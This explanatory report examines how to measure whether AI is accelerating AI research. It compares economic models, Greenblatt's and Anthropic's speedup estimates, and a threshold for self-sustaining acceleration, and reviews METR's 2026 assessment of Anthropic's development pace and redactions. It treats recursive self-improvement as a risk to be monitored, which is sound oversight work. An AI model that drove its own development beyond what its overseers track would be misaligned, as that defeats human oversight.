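| Elasticity of substitution | Staff 4x as fast | Staff 40x as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1x | 1x |
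| 0.5 (the same as Amdahl's law) | 1.6x | 1.95x |
| 1 | 2x | 6.3x |
| 2.58 | 2.3x | 15x |

If workers become 4x faster, every elasticity from 0.5 upwards gives a fairly similar estimate of how much AI progress speeds up, but if they become 40x faster, the estimates range from almost 2x to 15x. A company therefore can't learn much about its bottlenecks from a modest speedup or safely extrapolate from it to a large one.

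### What Whitfill and Wu found

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They examined how far the companies shifted from staff to computing power as chips became much cheaper relative to researchers. The dataset had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

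In the baseline model, the inputs to research are staff and computing power, and the estimated elasticity of substitution between them is 2.58. The alternative model replaces computing power with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the scale of its largest models, and the estimate falls to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour can't replace experiments at all.

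The two economic models disagree because AI models grew faster than chips got cheaper. Companies spent a growing share of their research money on computing power as its price fell, which suggests they were substituting it for staff. But if computing power is measured in near-frontier experiments instead, its price rose relative to staff and companies still spent more on it, which suggests that staff couldn't replace it.

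Whitfill and Wu say it isn't obvious which model is right, and the data are weak for both. They had no yearly figures for research computing power, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing power, a ratio that The Information had reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they warn that it could make the alternative estimate badly wrong. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used nine times as much computing power for experiments as for final training that year, though the two sources may define research and training differently. Using the wrong ratio would bias the results only if the true ratio changed over time. Whitfill and Wu also had to infer many wages from sources such as job postings and salary websites.

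They repeated the analysis in several ways, for example with DeepMind alone or without 2024, and say the results stayed qualitatively similar. But calculating the price of computing power differently lowers the baseline estimate from 2.58 to 0.89. That changes the result from substitutes to complements, though 0.89 is only about one standard error from the dividing line.

Whitfill and Wu also assume that AI contributed no research labour before 2025, so their data describe human researchers. AI agents might be better or worse than people at saving computing power. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. They suggest a direct test that gives research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power, and note that using AI labour instead of human labour would make the test cheaper.

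Without such a test, people tend to rely on analogies. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch AI's argument that inputs often complement each other in the rest of the economy, so we should expect some complementarity in AI research too. That is a reasonable starting assumption, but it gives no estimate of how strong the effect is.

### Progress that researchers don't make

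Better algorithms are only one source of AI progress, because companies also train each model with more computing power than the last.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research includes both sources in a rough calculation. His input is serial labor acceleration, so it already covers the whole company. He assumes that speeding up staff and computing power by the same factor would speed up algorithmic progress by that factor too, and gives labour an exponent of 0.55 and computing power 0.45. With computing power unchanged, staff who work 4x as fast give

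algorithmic progress = 4^0.55 = about 2.15x

He attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to algorithms and one-third to larger training runs, which researchers don't speed up:

AI progress = 2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3 = about 1.75x

Amdahl's law sets a maximum speedup because a project can't finish until every stage does. Here the two sources add together, so the slower one doesn't limit the total in the same way.

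The two-thirds share for algorithms may be too high. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates that algorithms for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model, become about three times as efficient each year, while the computing power used in training runs grows four to five times. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms would then account for only about 42% of progress, and Greenblatt's 1.75x would fall to about 1.5x. But they also cite an estimate of tenfold a year for all algorithmic progress, which would make the share 60% and Greenblatt's figure 1.7x.

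The contributions of algorithms and compute may also be hard to separate. Cunningham and colleagues cite Gundlach and colleagues, who found that algorithmic progress in pretraining was 2.5x a year at the largest scale but only 1.5x at small scale. If many new algorithms help only in larger training runs, faster researchers will find improvements that their company can't yet fully use.

A shortage of chips could raise the progress multiplier while slowing progress. If training runs grow half as fast as before and Greenblatt's other assumptions hold, progress without AI falls to 2/3 + 1/6, or 0.83 of its old rate. Progress with AI is 2/3 × 2.15 + 1/6, or 1.6 times that old rate, down from 1.77 times. The multiplier is the ratio of the two, so it rises from 1.77x to 1.6 ÷ 0.83, or 1.9x, because AI now accounts for a larger share of progress.

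### The disagreement as an exponent

Estimates of how much faster workers speed up AI progress come from different models, so they are easier to compare with a single number:

progress multiplier = (worker speedup)^k

If k is 1, all of the worker speedup becomes faster progress, and if k is 0, none of it does. This formula is only a way to compare the estimates, and none of the sources uses it as a model. The table shows the k calculated from each estimate and uses that k to convert two other speedups. The last column uses the 12x speedup that Anthropic staff reported for the company's best unreleased model.

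| Estimate | What it implies | k | Progress at 4x | Progress at 12x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | 4x gives about 1.75x | 0.40 | 1.75x | 2.7x |
| AI Futures Project, as Greenblatt understands its model | About 8x gives 2x | 0.33 | 1.6x | 2.3x |
| Anthropic | About 40x gives 2x | 0.19 | 1.3x | 1.6x |

The 8x figure is Greenblatt's reading of a model from the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, which did not state the figure itself. In his own model, a doubling takes a worker speedup of about 5.3x. This gives a k of 0.42 instead of 0.40 because his formula isn't exactly a power of the worker speedup.

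Anthropic's figure comes from the Mythos Preview system card, which estimates that the 4x speedup reported by Anthropic's staff made overall progress less than twice as fast. Doubling the pace of progress through faster staff alone would take a speedup "roughly an order of magnitude larger", or about 40x. That wording is loose, and if it means anything from 20x to 60x, k is between 0.17 and 0.23.

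Greenblatt is very sceptical of this and thinks a 40x serial labor acceleration would much more than double the pace of progress. He acknowledges that Anthropic may only have meant that its survey answers, which don't correspond to any precise kind of speedup, would reach 40x when progress doubled. He wants the company to publish the model behind its claim or have others review it privately.

Several differences could explain the gap. Anthropic's staff described their own work, whereas Greenblatt's figure covers the whole company, so Anthropic's figure has to be high enough to make up for bottlenecks between people as well as the shortage of computing power. By Amdahl's law, if AI made about 83% of the company's work 40 times as fast and didn't help with the rest, the company would be 5.3 times as fast, which is Greenblatt's figure for a doubling. Staff also tend to overestimate their speedups,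 but this probably isn't enough on its own, since dividing 40x by 1.49, the factor by which participants overestimated in METR's first trial, still leaves 27x.

The dispute could also be about computing power. If algorithms account for two-thirds of AI progress, an elasticity of 0.6 in the equal-weights model would mean that staff had to work 40 times as fast to double that progress. With an elasticity of 0.5, no speedup would be enough. Greenblatt leans towards an elasticity close to 1 and expects his formula to work for increases of up to about 30x, though he accepts that the formula could be quite different for larger ones.

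Greenblatt also considers any labour exponent from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible, which gives a progress multiplier between 1.3x and 2.1x for a 4x labour speedup. This corresponds to a k of 0.21 to 0.53, and the lower end is close to Anthropic's 0.19. A company that spends its money efficiently should have a labour exponent equal to labour's share of research spending, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. An exponent of one-third would make Greenblatt's result 1.4x and k about 0.24, though that share reflects old budgets and applies only to small changes.

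Anthropic also allows for diminishing returns, which Greenblatt sets aside because he calculates the immediate effect on progress. If each improvement makes the next one harder to find, a one-time speedup raises the pace of progress at first, but the effect fades. A k calculated over several years would therefore be lower than one calculated for the first month.

Anthropic's more concrete reason for caution came from the first weeks of internal use, when staff claimed several times that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution on its own. When the company followed up, it found that the contributions were real but smaller than, or different from, what staff had first claimed. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic acknowledges that it checked only the positive claims, so it could have missed contributions that nobody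 noticed.

The two sides disagree about k but have similar estimates of how much AI was accelerating progress at the time. Greenblatt's guess of a 1.55x labour speedup gives a 1.2x speedup in progress in his model, and Anthropic's 4x gives 1.3x with a k of 0.19. They disagree more about what happens next, because Greenblatt expects further gains in labour speed to have a much larger effect.

### Amodei's estimate

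In February 2026, Amodei estimated a total speedup of 15% to 20%, up from about 5% six months earlier. Anthropic staff reported a median speedup of 2x that same month. Amodei's February estimate and the staff median together give a k of 0.20 to 0.26, close to the 0.19 implied by the company's later statement.

This only weakly supports a low k. If the staff overestimated by a factor of 1.49, their true speedup was 1.34x, and Amodei's figures give a k of 0.47 to 0.62, above Greenblatt's central estimate. A worker speedup this uncertain can't give a reliable k. Amodei was also giving a rough personal judgement about coding models, which may leave out other ways that AI helps with research.

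Until someone measures k more directly, anyone converting a worker speedup into a speedup in AI progress should give a range. With k between 0.19 and 0.53, a 2x worker speedup would make AI progress 1.1 to 1.4 times as fast, and a 4x worker speedup would make it 1.3 to 2.1 times as fast.

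## Whether one measurement can show self-acceleration

Even an exact progress multiplier describes a single date, while self-acceleration depends on what happens to the multiplier as the models improve.

Two laboratories could both measure a 2x speedup with the same model, which scores 160 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. In laboratory A, AI has taken over the routine half of the research and does it almost instantly. Models that scored 150 could already do that half, and better models can't do any of the rest. In laboratory B, each new model takes over more of the work, and every five points on the index multiply the speedup by about 1.4.

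| Model's index score | Laboratory A | Laboratory B |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 2x | 1x |
| 155 | 2x | 1.4x |
| 160 (today) | 2x | 2x |
| 165 | 2x | 2.8x |
| 170 | 2x | 4x |

A trial with today's model gives a 2x speedup in both laboratories. The laboratories differ in the slope, which is how much the multiplier rises for each index point. The slope is zero in laboratory A, and in laboratory B it is ln 1.41 ÷ 5 ≈ 0.07, or about 7% per point.

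A positive slope is still not enough for self-sustaining acceleration, because progress also gets harder. Suppose each index point takes 10% more research than the one before. Ten points later, laboratory B works twice as fast as today, but each point takes 2.6 times as much research, so B's progress has slowed to 0.77 times today's pace. B accelerates only if its multiplier grows by a larger percentage with each point than the research required.

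### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues turn this comparison into a formula. They start from algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when researchers halve the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of capability. Acceleration is self-sustaining if the growth rate of efficiency rises as efficiency rises, with human labour and computing power held fixed. The growth rate is the year's improvements divided by the current level, so a 1% rise in efficiency has to increase the year's improvements by more than 1%.

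Higher efficiency affects later improvements in two ways. It changes how hard the next improvement is to find, and d is the percentage change in improvements that results directly from 1% more efficiency. It also makes AI more capable, which adds to research effort, which produces more improvements. This chain has three elasticities:

- c is the response of AI capability to algorithmic efficiency.
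- m is the response of research effort to AI capability.
- r is the response of improvements to research effort.

Elasticities along a chain multiply, so the condition is

d + r × m × c > 1

In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, d is well below 1, so steady growth there takes more and more research. Subtracting d from both sides and dividing by 1 − d, which is positive when d is below 1, gives

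(r ÷ (1 − d)) × m × c > 1

The first factor is the return to research. The ratio of r to d can be calculated from past growth rates, so nobody has to measure the two separately. If efficiency has grown at a steady rate while research effort also grew, the extra effort must have just offset the rising difficulty. The return to research is then the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort.

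Cunningham and colleagues estimate that efficiency and effort each grow threefold a year. The efficiency figure is a 2024 estimate for pretraining. The effort figure is rougher and reflects growth in company staff and in the world's stock of AI chips. The two figures give a return to research of ln 3 ÷ ln 3, or 1.

For c they use 6.5, the slope of the index against the logarithm of training compute across many models. They assume that better algorithms and more computing power raise capability in the same way, so tripling efficiency adds 6.5 × ln 3, or 7.1 index points. That leaves m, for which they have almost no direct evidence. To satisfy the condition it must exceed

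1 ÷ (1 × 6.5) = 0.15 per index point

The same threshold follows without the algebra. Tripling efficiency adds 7.1 points. Tripling it again at the same pace takes three times the research effort, so those 7.1 points have to make AI at least three times as useful to research. That works out to about 15% per point (ln 3 ÷ 7.1 ≈ 0.15). Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so by this estimate Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to Opus 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

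### Testing the 4x and the 12x

Cunningham and colleagues test the condition with the 4x that Anthropic's staff reported for Mythos Preview. They start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when the evidence on engineering tasks didn't clearly show any speedup. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more, so

ln 4 ÷ 16 = 0.087, or about 9% a point

Multiplying the three factors gives 1 × 0.087 × 6.5 = 0.56, a little over half the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration.

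The 16 points are for Opus 4.8 but the 4x speedup is for Mythos Preview, so the slope is less than 9% a point if Mythos Preview scores higher. The 4x is also self-reported, while the starting point draws on METR's first trial, so any exaggeration by the staff raises the slope. Dividing the 4x by the perception gap in that trial lowers the slope to 6% a point.

The later 12x speedup, from informal staff polls, would reach the 15% threshold only if it had arisen within about 17 points of a model that gave no speedup (ln 12 ÷ 0.15 = 16.6). At 15 points a year, the 20 months from the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet to October 2026 amount to 25 points, which gives a slope of 10%. If Anthropic gained points faster, the slope is lower.

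However, a 20-month average can hide a steep recent rise. The 12x was double what staff had reported a few months earlier. At the threshold, the speedup doubles every ln 2 ÷ 0.15, or 4.6 points, which the best models gain in just under four months. Taken at face value, the latest two polls are therefore close to the threshold.

Even if every employee answered accurately, the reported worker speedups would be larger than the gain in research effort, which also depends on computing power. The table applies the range of labour exponents from the previous section to a 12x worker speedup.

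| Labour's exponent | Research effort at 12x | Points within which the 12x must arise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (only labour matters) | 12x | 17 |
| 0.55 (Greenblatt's central value) | 3.9x | 9 |
| 1/3 (labour's share of the cost of training models) | 2.3x | 5.5 |

With an exponent of 0.55, workers would have to gain 27% per point to raise research effort by 15%. The two latest polls would then meet the condition only if they were less than 2.6 points apart.

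### How firm the threshold is

Cunningham and colleagues call their calibration very rough, and the threshold moves a lot with its inputs.

| Assumption changed | Return to research | Threshold per point |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.15 |
| Algorithms become 3.5x as efficient each year | 1.14 | 0.13 |
| Algorithms become 10x as efficient each year | 2.1 | 0.07 |
| Research effort grows 5x a year | 0.68 | 0.23 |

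They cite 3.5x and 10x as estimates of all algorithmic progress, including the stages after pretraining. With the 10x, the 9% slope would be above the threshold and their conclusion would reverse. But 10x is hard to reconcile with a c of 6.5. Training compute grows four- to fivefold a year, so 10x algorithmic progress would multiply effective compute by about 45 a year. With that c, this would add 25 index points a year, but the best models gain about 15. The threefold estimate gives 17 points a year.

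The last row of the table matters because Cunningham and colleagues leave out the recent growth of inference for research. If research effort is now growing faster than threefold a year without a matching rise in progress, AI has to help more to make up for the lower returns.

The value of c is also uncertain, because algorithms that work only in very large training runs would eventually stop raising capability if the supply of chips were fixed. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme formula in which capability then stops growing. They point out that researchers may have found large-scale algorithms because their supply of chips kept growing, and might look for different ones if it stopped growing.

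Other omissions make the test too strict. The calibration ignores the loop in which more capable AI earns its developer more money to buy chips, because that loop is slower. And m has probably been rising. Cunningham and colleagues note that the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. So a past average slope of 9% doesn't rule out a slope above the threshold soon.

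They offer another way to estimate m that doesn't rely on staff opinions. Suppose one more index point is worth as much as running 15% to 30% more AI agents, a range they derive from older work on trading training compute against inference. If a company divides its budget efficiently, m is that percentage times the share of research spending that goes to inference. For m to reach 0.15, inference would have to take about half of all research spending at 30%, and all of it at 15%. A company can calculate that share much more easily than a productivity multiplier.

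### Fast progress without amplification

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, by Mikhail Burtsev of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences, arrives at a closely related condition from a different model. It helps explain how laboratory A can move quickly without accelerating itself. In simplified form, the model is

speed of progress = baseline productivity × ease of further progress × boost from AI feedback

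Ease falls as capability rises, at a rate that Burtsev calls hardening. The boost rises with capability, at a rate he calls the recursive gain. Only some of the potential gain reaches the next model, because reviewers reject some AI-written work and other work never gets the experiments it needs. His reproduction number combines the three:

reproduction number = recursive gain × share that gets through ÷ hardening

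The reproduction number doesn't depend on baseline productivity. Suppose a laboratory gains 10 points a year, hardening is 10% a point, and feedback adds 5% a point after losses, so the reproduction number is 0.5. After ten more points, the laboratory's pace has fallen to about 6 points a year (10 × e^−0.5). If something doubled everyone's productivity whichever model they used, the laboratory would start at 20 points a year and slow to about 12. It would move twice as fast throughout, but its reproduction number would still be 0.5 and it would slow by the same proportion. If feedback instead added 15% a point, the reproduction number would be 1.5, and the original laboratory would speed up from 10 points a year to about 16.5 over the same ten points.

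Laboratory A's 2x speedup behaves like higher baseline productivity, since better models don't change it. Laboratory B's 2x speedup is a feedback effect. If research gets 10% harder with each point of progress and all of B's gain reaches the next model, B's reproduction number is 0.7.

A reproduction number above 1 may not show at first, because an improvement takes time to raise research productivity. With the half-year delay Burtsev uses, an extra gain takes at least 3.6 years to double when the reproduction number is 1.1, and at least 10 months when it is 1.5. Doing more research brings the doubling time closer to these minimums but can't bring it below them without a shorter development cycle.

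In one of Burtsev's simulations, the reproduction number rises modestly above 1, then falls back below it well before AI reaches the level he labels artificial general intelligence. AI still reaches that level in about 13 years, compared with 24 without feedback. In another simulation, the number never reaches 1 and AI takes about 21 years. Burtsev chose the parameters to illustrate different kinds of behaviour, and says that nobody has yet estimated the gain or the hardening directly.

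### Several models at one date

Burtsev argues that distinguishing ordinary fast progress from self-amplification requires estimates of both quantities across successive development cycles. A laboratory that keeps its old models can estimate the recursive gain without waiting for new cycles, by giving the same researchers models from several past cycles in the same month.

For each task, the organisers would randomly assign one of, say, five models spaced over 20 index points. They would then fit nearly the same formula as METR's first trial, with the model's score in place of whether AI was allowed:

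log T = a + d × log F − s × index score + error

T and F are the actual and forecast times, as in that trial, a varies by researcher, and s is the worker speedup gained per index point. In both imagined laboratories, a task that takes 10 hours without AI takes 5 hours with today's model. With a model that scores 150, the task takes 5 hours in laboratory A and 10 hours in laboratory B. The trial would estimate s as zero in A and 0.07 in B.

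Nobody has to work without AI, as in METR's pilot with a fine-tuning script. Since s depends only on differences between models, it also isn't affected if researchers have become worse at working unaided. The trial needn't be large. If task times varied as much as in METR's first trial and the slope were the same for everyone, 250 tasks would give s to within about one percentage point. With only two models five points apart, the margin would be about three points.

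A study also needs more than two models to detect a rising slope. Suppose four models, each five points above the last, give speedups of 1.1x, 1.3x, 1.8x and 3.2x. The average slope is 7% a point, but between the newest two models it is 12%. Comparing only the oldest and newest models would hide the rise in slope that Cunningham and colleagues suspect.

Economists have run trials of this kind outside AI research. Merali (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, assigned 300 professional translators to one of 13 language models or to none. A tenfold increase in a model's training compute made them 12.3% faster. Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of c implies that tenfold compute adds 15 index points, so the slope is about 0.8% per point. Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, repeated the design with more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. Each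 year of progress in models cut the time for a task by 8%. Even if models gained only 10 points a year, the slope would again be about 0.8% per point.

These workers look much more like laboratory A than laboratory B. Access to any of the 13 models raised their base pay per minute, which depends almost entirely on speed, by 81%, while newer models added little. The 8% may even overstate the effect of better models, because Merali places workers without AI at the same point on the time axis as a model released in November 2022. Part of the slope therefore probably reflects the difference between having AI and not having it.

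The result is only weak evidence about AI research, though. The tasks took about 26 minutes on average, and participants used a chat window with limited access to tools. On tasks that involved several steps with outside software, the yearly gain was 4.8%, which chance could explain. Those tasks are the closest to what coding agents now do for researchers.

METR's pilot is more relevant because its participants did engineering for AI research with recent models. Its 1.8x speedup from Opus 4.6 to Fable 5 implies a slope of 12% per index point if the models are 5 points apart, and 6% if they are 10 apart. Measuring a third model would show whether the slope was rising.

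### What the trial would still miss

A trial with several models replaces the time series for only one of the three factors. The return to research and the response of capability to algorithms still have to be estimated from years of historical data, so the threshold that s has to pass is only as reliable as those data. Organisers also have to convert s from workers to research effort, and that conversion depends on the disputed question of how far staff can make up for a shortage of experiments.

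The slope describes only existing models. Laboratory A's flat line would end abruptly if a new model could do the other half of the research. Laboratory B's rising line could flatten if its gains were part of what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient reduces the total computing power needed to 55% of the original, and even if the process needed none, the total would be 50%. Researchers might work faster with every new model while progress stalled on the process that AI can't improve.

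Timing people also misses what AI does without them. In Merali's second trial, expert graders scored the work on analytical and writing tasks out of 7. The strongest models averaged more than 6 working alone, but people working with AI averaged about 4.35 whichever model they had. If people also made the best models' output worse in AI research, s would understate what better models could add once a company let agents finish some work on their own.

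Learning effects can also distort s, making it too high if researchers have lost the habits that suited the older models and too low if they haven't yet adapted to the newest ones.

Some feedback also passes between companies. In Burtsev's extension to several laboratories, if two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.8 and each passes on gains worth 0.3 to the other, their joint number is 1.1. Each would measure its own number as below 1, even though the two together were amplifying their own progress.

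## Checking a speedup against measured progress

If AI makes a company's research much faster, its models should be improving faster than they used to. A company that has kept the scores of its past models can check this, because the two quantities are related:

change in pace = progress multiplier × change in pace without AI

The change in pace is the current rate of progress divided by the rate in an earlier period, when AI helped little. Suppose a laboratory gains points on a capability index 1.9 times as fast as before, and the estimated progress multiplier from a survey is 3x. That estimate can be right only if, without AI, the laboratory would now progress at about 63% of its earlier pace. This is possible, since ideas get harder to find, but the laboratory would need evidence for it.

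On 5 November 2026, METR published a check of this kind on Anthropic.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), this equalled about two and a half people working full time. Besides the interviews, benchmark scores and figures for spending on agents, they had data on the efficiency of Anthropic's algorithms over time, the computing power used for each kind of training, headcount, which staff had contributed to progress, and forecasts for a future model.

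METR submitted a report of about 100 pages to Anthropic, which redacted most of the key evidence, including, as thezvi notes, the analysis of bottlenecks. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised by a figure closer to 1.3x or 3x. Scripps News reports some disagreement within the team. METR considers a clear acceleration surprising because research has diminishing returns and progress depends on larger training runs, so other inputs would have to grow remarkably to cause one.

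### Which models go into the estimate

The main public evidence comes from the AECI, Anthropic's internal capability index. Since October 2025, scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate varies a lot depending on which models and methods are used.

| Estimate | Change in pace |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 | 1.7x |
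| METR, with newer unreleased models | 1.9x (1.5x to 2.8x) |
| METR, across alternative choices of analysis | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| METR, with models from all developers | 1.4x |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2x (1.3x to 3x plausible) |

Even a small revision, from 1.7x to 1.9x, can imply a much faster recent pace. Suppose a laboratory gained 10 points a year until October 2025. By July 2026, its best released model scores 12.75 points more than its best model in October 2025, a pace of 17 points a year, or 1.7x. By October 2026, it has an unreleased model that scores 19 points more than its best model a year earlier, or 1.9x. The last three months then brought 6.25 points, a pace of 25 points a year, or 2.5x. One unusually strong model at the end could produce the same result, so this would be weak evidence of a further acceleration.

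thezvi argues that the newer, unreleased internal models score too high for progress to have jumped once at Mythos and then continued at its old pace.

The 1.4x figure is harder to interpret. Bot Mutiny reports that METR gives two possible explanations for the gap between 1.4x and 1.9x. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, in which case 1.9x is probably too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case the pooled figure could be the misleading one. The gap could also be real, if other developers have accelerated less.

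Combining companies' figures can also distort a growth rate. Todd calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2x in 2024, 4.7x in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8x in early 2026. But OpenAI's revenue was growing 3x to 4x a year and Anthropic's 10x, and much of the apparent acceleration came from Anthropic's growing share of the total. A capability index that pools companies can likewise speed up or slow down when one company's models make up more of the recent data.

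The result also depends on the baseline. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the company's normal pace were 25% faster than METR's baseline, the 1.9x figure would fall to 1.5x.

### Ruling out training compute

METR is confident that Anthropic's acceleration did not come from faster growth in the computing power used for training. Anthropic kept increasing that computing power, but steady growth adds about the same number of index points every year, so computing power could explain a faster pace only if its growth rate had risen.

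A rough calculation shows how large that rise would have to be. Cunningham and colleagues' calibration, used earlier, has capability rising by 6.5 points for each unit of the logarithm of training compute. Suppose a company used to gain 15 points a year while its training compute grew 4.5-fold. To reach 1.9 times that pace, it needs another 13.5 points a year. Getting them from compute alone would take

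4.5 × e^(13.5 ÷ 6.5) = about 36-fold growth a year.

METR had figures for the computing power used in each area of training, so it would almost certainly have noticed a change from 4.5-fold to 36-fold growth. A smaller rise would be harder to see and could still explain part of the acceleration.

Even after training compute is ruled out, several causes besides AI could explain faster progress. The company may have hired more researchers, run more experiments, bought better data or had more good ideas than usual. METR saw headcount figures and, when looking for bottlenecks, examined the supply of computing power for experiments, but the public can't tell how much each cause contributed.

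### The 80% due to AI

METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Cotra, who did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted report, says Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI. The 80% estimate is therefore the hardest of METR's main figures to check.

The remaining public evidence is the argument against training compute and staff testimony, which METR finds hard to interpret. Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, though there were signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. The Indian Express reports that METR found AI's contribution growing over time. Other causes probably played a large role in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

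To convert the 80% into a progress multiplier, take the extra pace of 0.9 and credit 0.72 of it to AI. Without AI, Anthropic would then be improving its models at 1.18 times the old pace, so

progress multiplier = 1.9 ÷ 1.18 = 1.6x.

If AI accounted for only half of the acceleration, the multiplier would be 1.3x. Both this figure and the 1.6x assume that AI contributed nothing before October 2025. Amodei thought AI was already speeding up progress by about 5% that summer, which would raise the 1.6x to about 1.7x.

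This calculation combines an 80% figure for October 2026 with a 1.9x average over the preceding year. If AI's share was smaller at the start of that year, its average effect was smaller too, and its current effect could be larger if the pace has kept rising.

### Comparing progress with the staff polls

Anthropic's staff reported a 12x worker speedup in October. If AI caused all of the 1.9x acceleration, the exponent k that converts a worker speedup into faster progress is ln 1.9 ÷ ln 12, or about 0.26. If AI caused 80% of the acceleration, adding only its part to the old pace gives 1.72x and a k of about 0.22. Comparing progress with what it would have been without AI this year gives a stricter 1.6x and a k of 0.19. This matches the k implied by Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview and is well below the 0.40 implied by Ryan Greenblatt's model.

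These comparisons set the speedup from an October poll against a year of progress. Staff reported much smaller speedups for most of that year, and faster research takes months to reach a finished model. As a rough correction, suppose the true speedup was 2x for the first five months, 4x for the next four and 6x for the last three, in line with the earlier surveys. The geometric mean over the year is then about 3.3x.

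| Worker speedup | k if progress is 1.9x | k if it is 1.72x | k if it is 1.6x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12x, from the October polls | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| 3.3x, a rough average for the year | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.40 |

Matching the dates roughly doubles k. The higher values assume staff reported their speedups accurately. If they exaggerated, the true worker speedup was smaller and k is even higher.

The 12x also covers only the staff who answered the polls, while the 1.9x covers the output of the whole company. The baselines differ too. Staff answering the polls were comparing themselves with having no AI, while the benchmark estimate uses a period in which they already had some.

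Cotra works in the opposite direction, inferring researchers' speedup from progress. She starts with a doubling in the pace of overall progress. Since algorithms are only one source of progress, they must have improved more than twice as fast as before, perhaps 2.5x to 3x as fast if they supply between two-thirds and half of ordinary progress. She uses 2x to 3x to allow for uncertainty about how much AI contributed.

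Researchers also need computing power for experiments, and Cotra assumes that it matters as much as labour. With computing power growing no faster than before, labour has to speed up by the square of the gain in algorithms, or 4x to 9x. Finally, a company that finds improvements faster also uses up the easy ones faster, while its human workforce still grows at its old rate, so AI must help more each month to hold the new pace. She estimates a labour speedup of about 10x, with a lot of uncertainty, and finds that it fits the staff's 12x surprisingly well.

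The fit depends on her assumption of equal importance. If algorithmic progress is 2.5 times as fast, the required speedup is 6.3x with a labour exponent of one-half, 3.7x with an exponent of 0.7, and almost 16x with an exponent of one-third, all before the adjustment for harder ideas. Because the plausible range is so wide, a match with 12x is weak evidence that the staff were right.

### Anthropic's own estimates

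Anthropic had published several estimates of its own before METR's assessment. Some compare research with how it would have gone without AI, and others compare the current pace with the past pace.

| Date | Document | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | System card for Mythos Preview | Less than 2x |
| August 2026 | Risk Report, public version | Significantly faster, but not yet 2x |
| August 2026 | Risk Report, private version | Just below 2x, possibly above |
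| September 2026 | System card for Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5x |
| By November 2026 | System card for Haiku 5.5 | About 1.7x |

In its public Risk Report, Anthropic lowered its confidence that it was still below 2x. Benzinga (2026) reports that the company did so because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate and no longer registered gains.

METR also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that that version's central estimate was just below 2x. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also considered a figure above 2x plausible. METR calculated a 1.97x acceleration from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". The estimate is too uncertain to meaningfully distinguish 1.97x from 2x.

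METR concluded that Anthropic's public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low. They objected to how the company described the pace of development, which bears on whether it had reached its early-warning threshold.

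The later figure of 1.5x is a lower bound, and the 1.7x figure excludes the newest unreleased models from its comparison of the current pace with the past, so neither shows that research slowed after August. A company that publishes a series of these estimates should keep the definition and the set of models the same, or recalculate the old figures whenever either changes.

### Responses to the assessment

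Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who defended the redactions, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. In his statement, carried by ETV Bharat, he said AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was hard to say exactly how much. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks".

A month later, Anthropic repeated to a committee of the British House of Commons that it broadly agreed with METR's conclusions. Its letter answering the committee's questions, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), dated 4 December, gave only METR's estimates, and the company refused to supply the unredacted report. Anthropic's agreement adds some support because it has seen all of the evidence, but it isn't an independent check because Anthropic also supplied that evidence.

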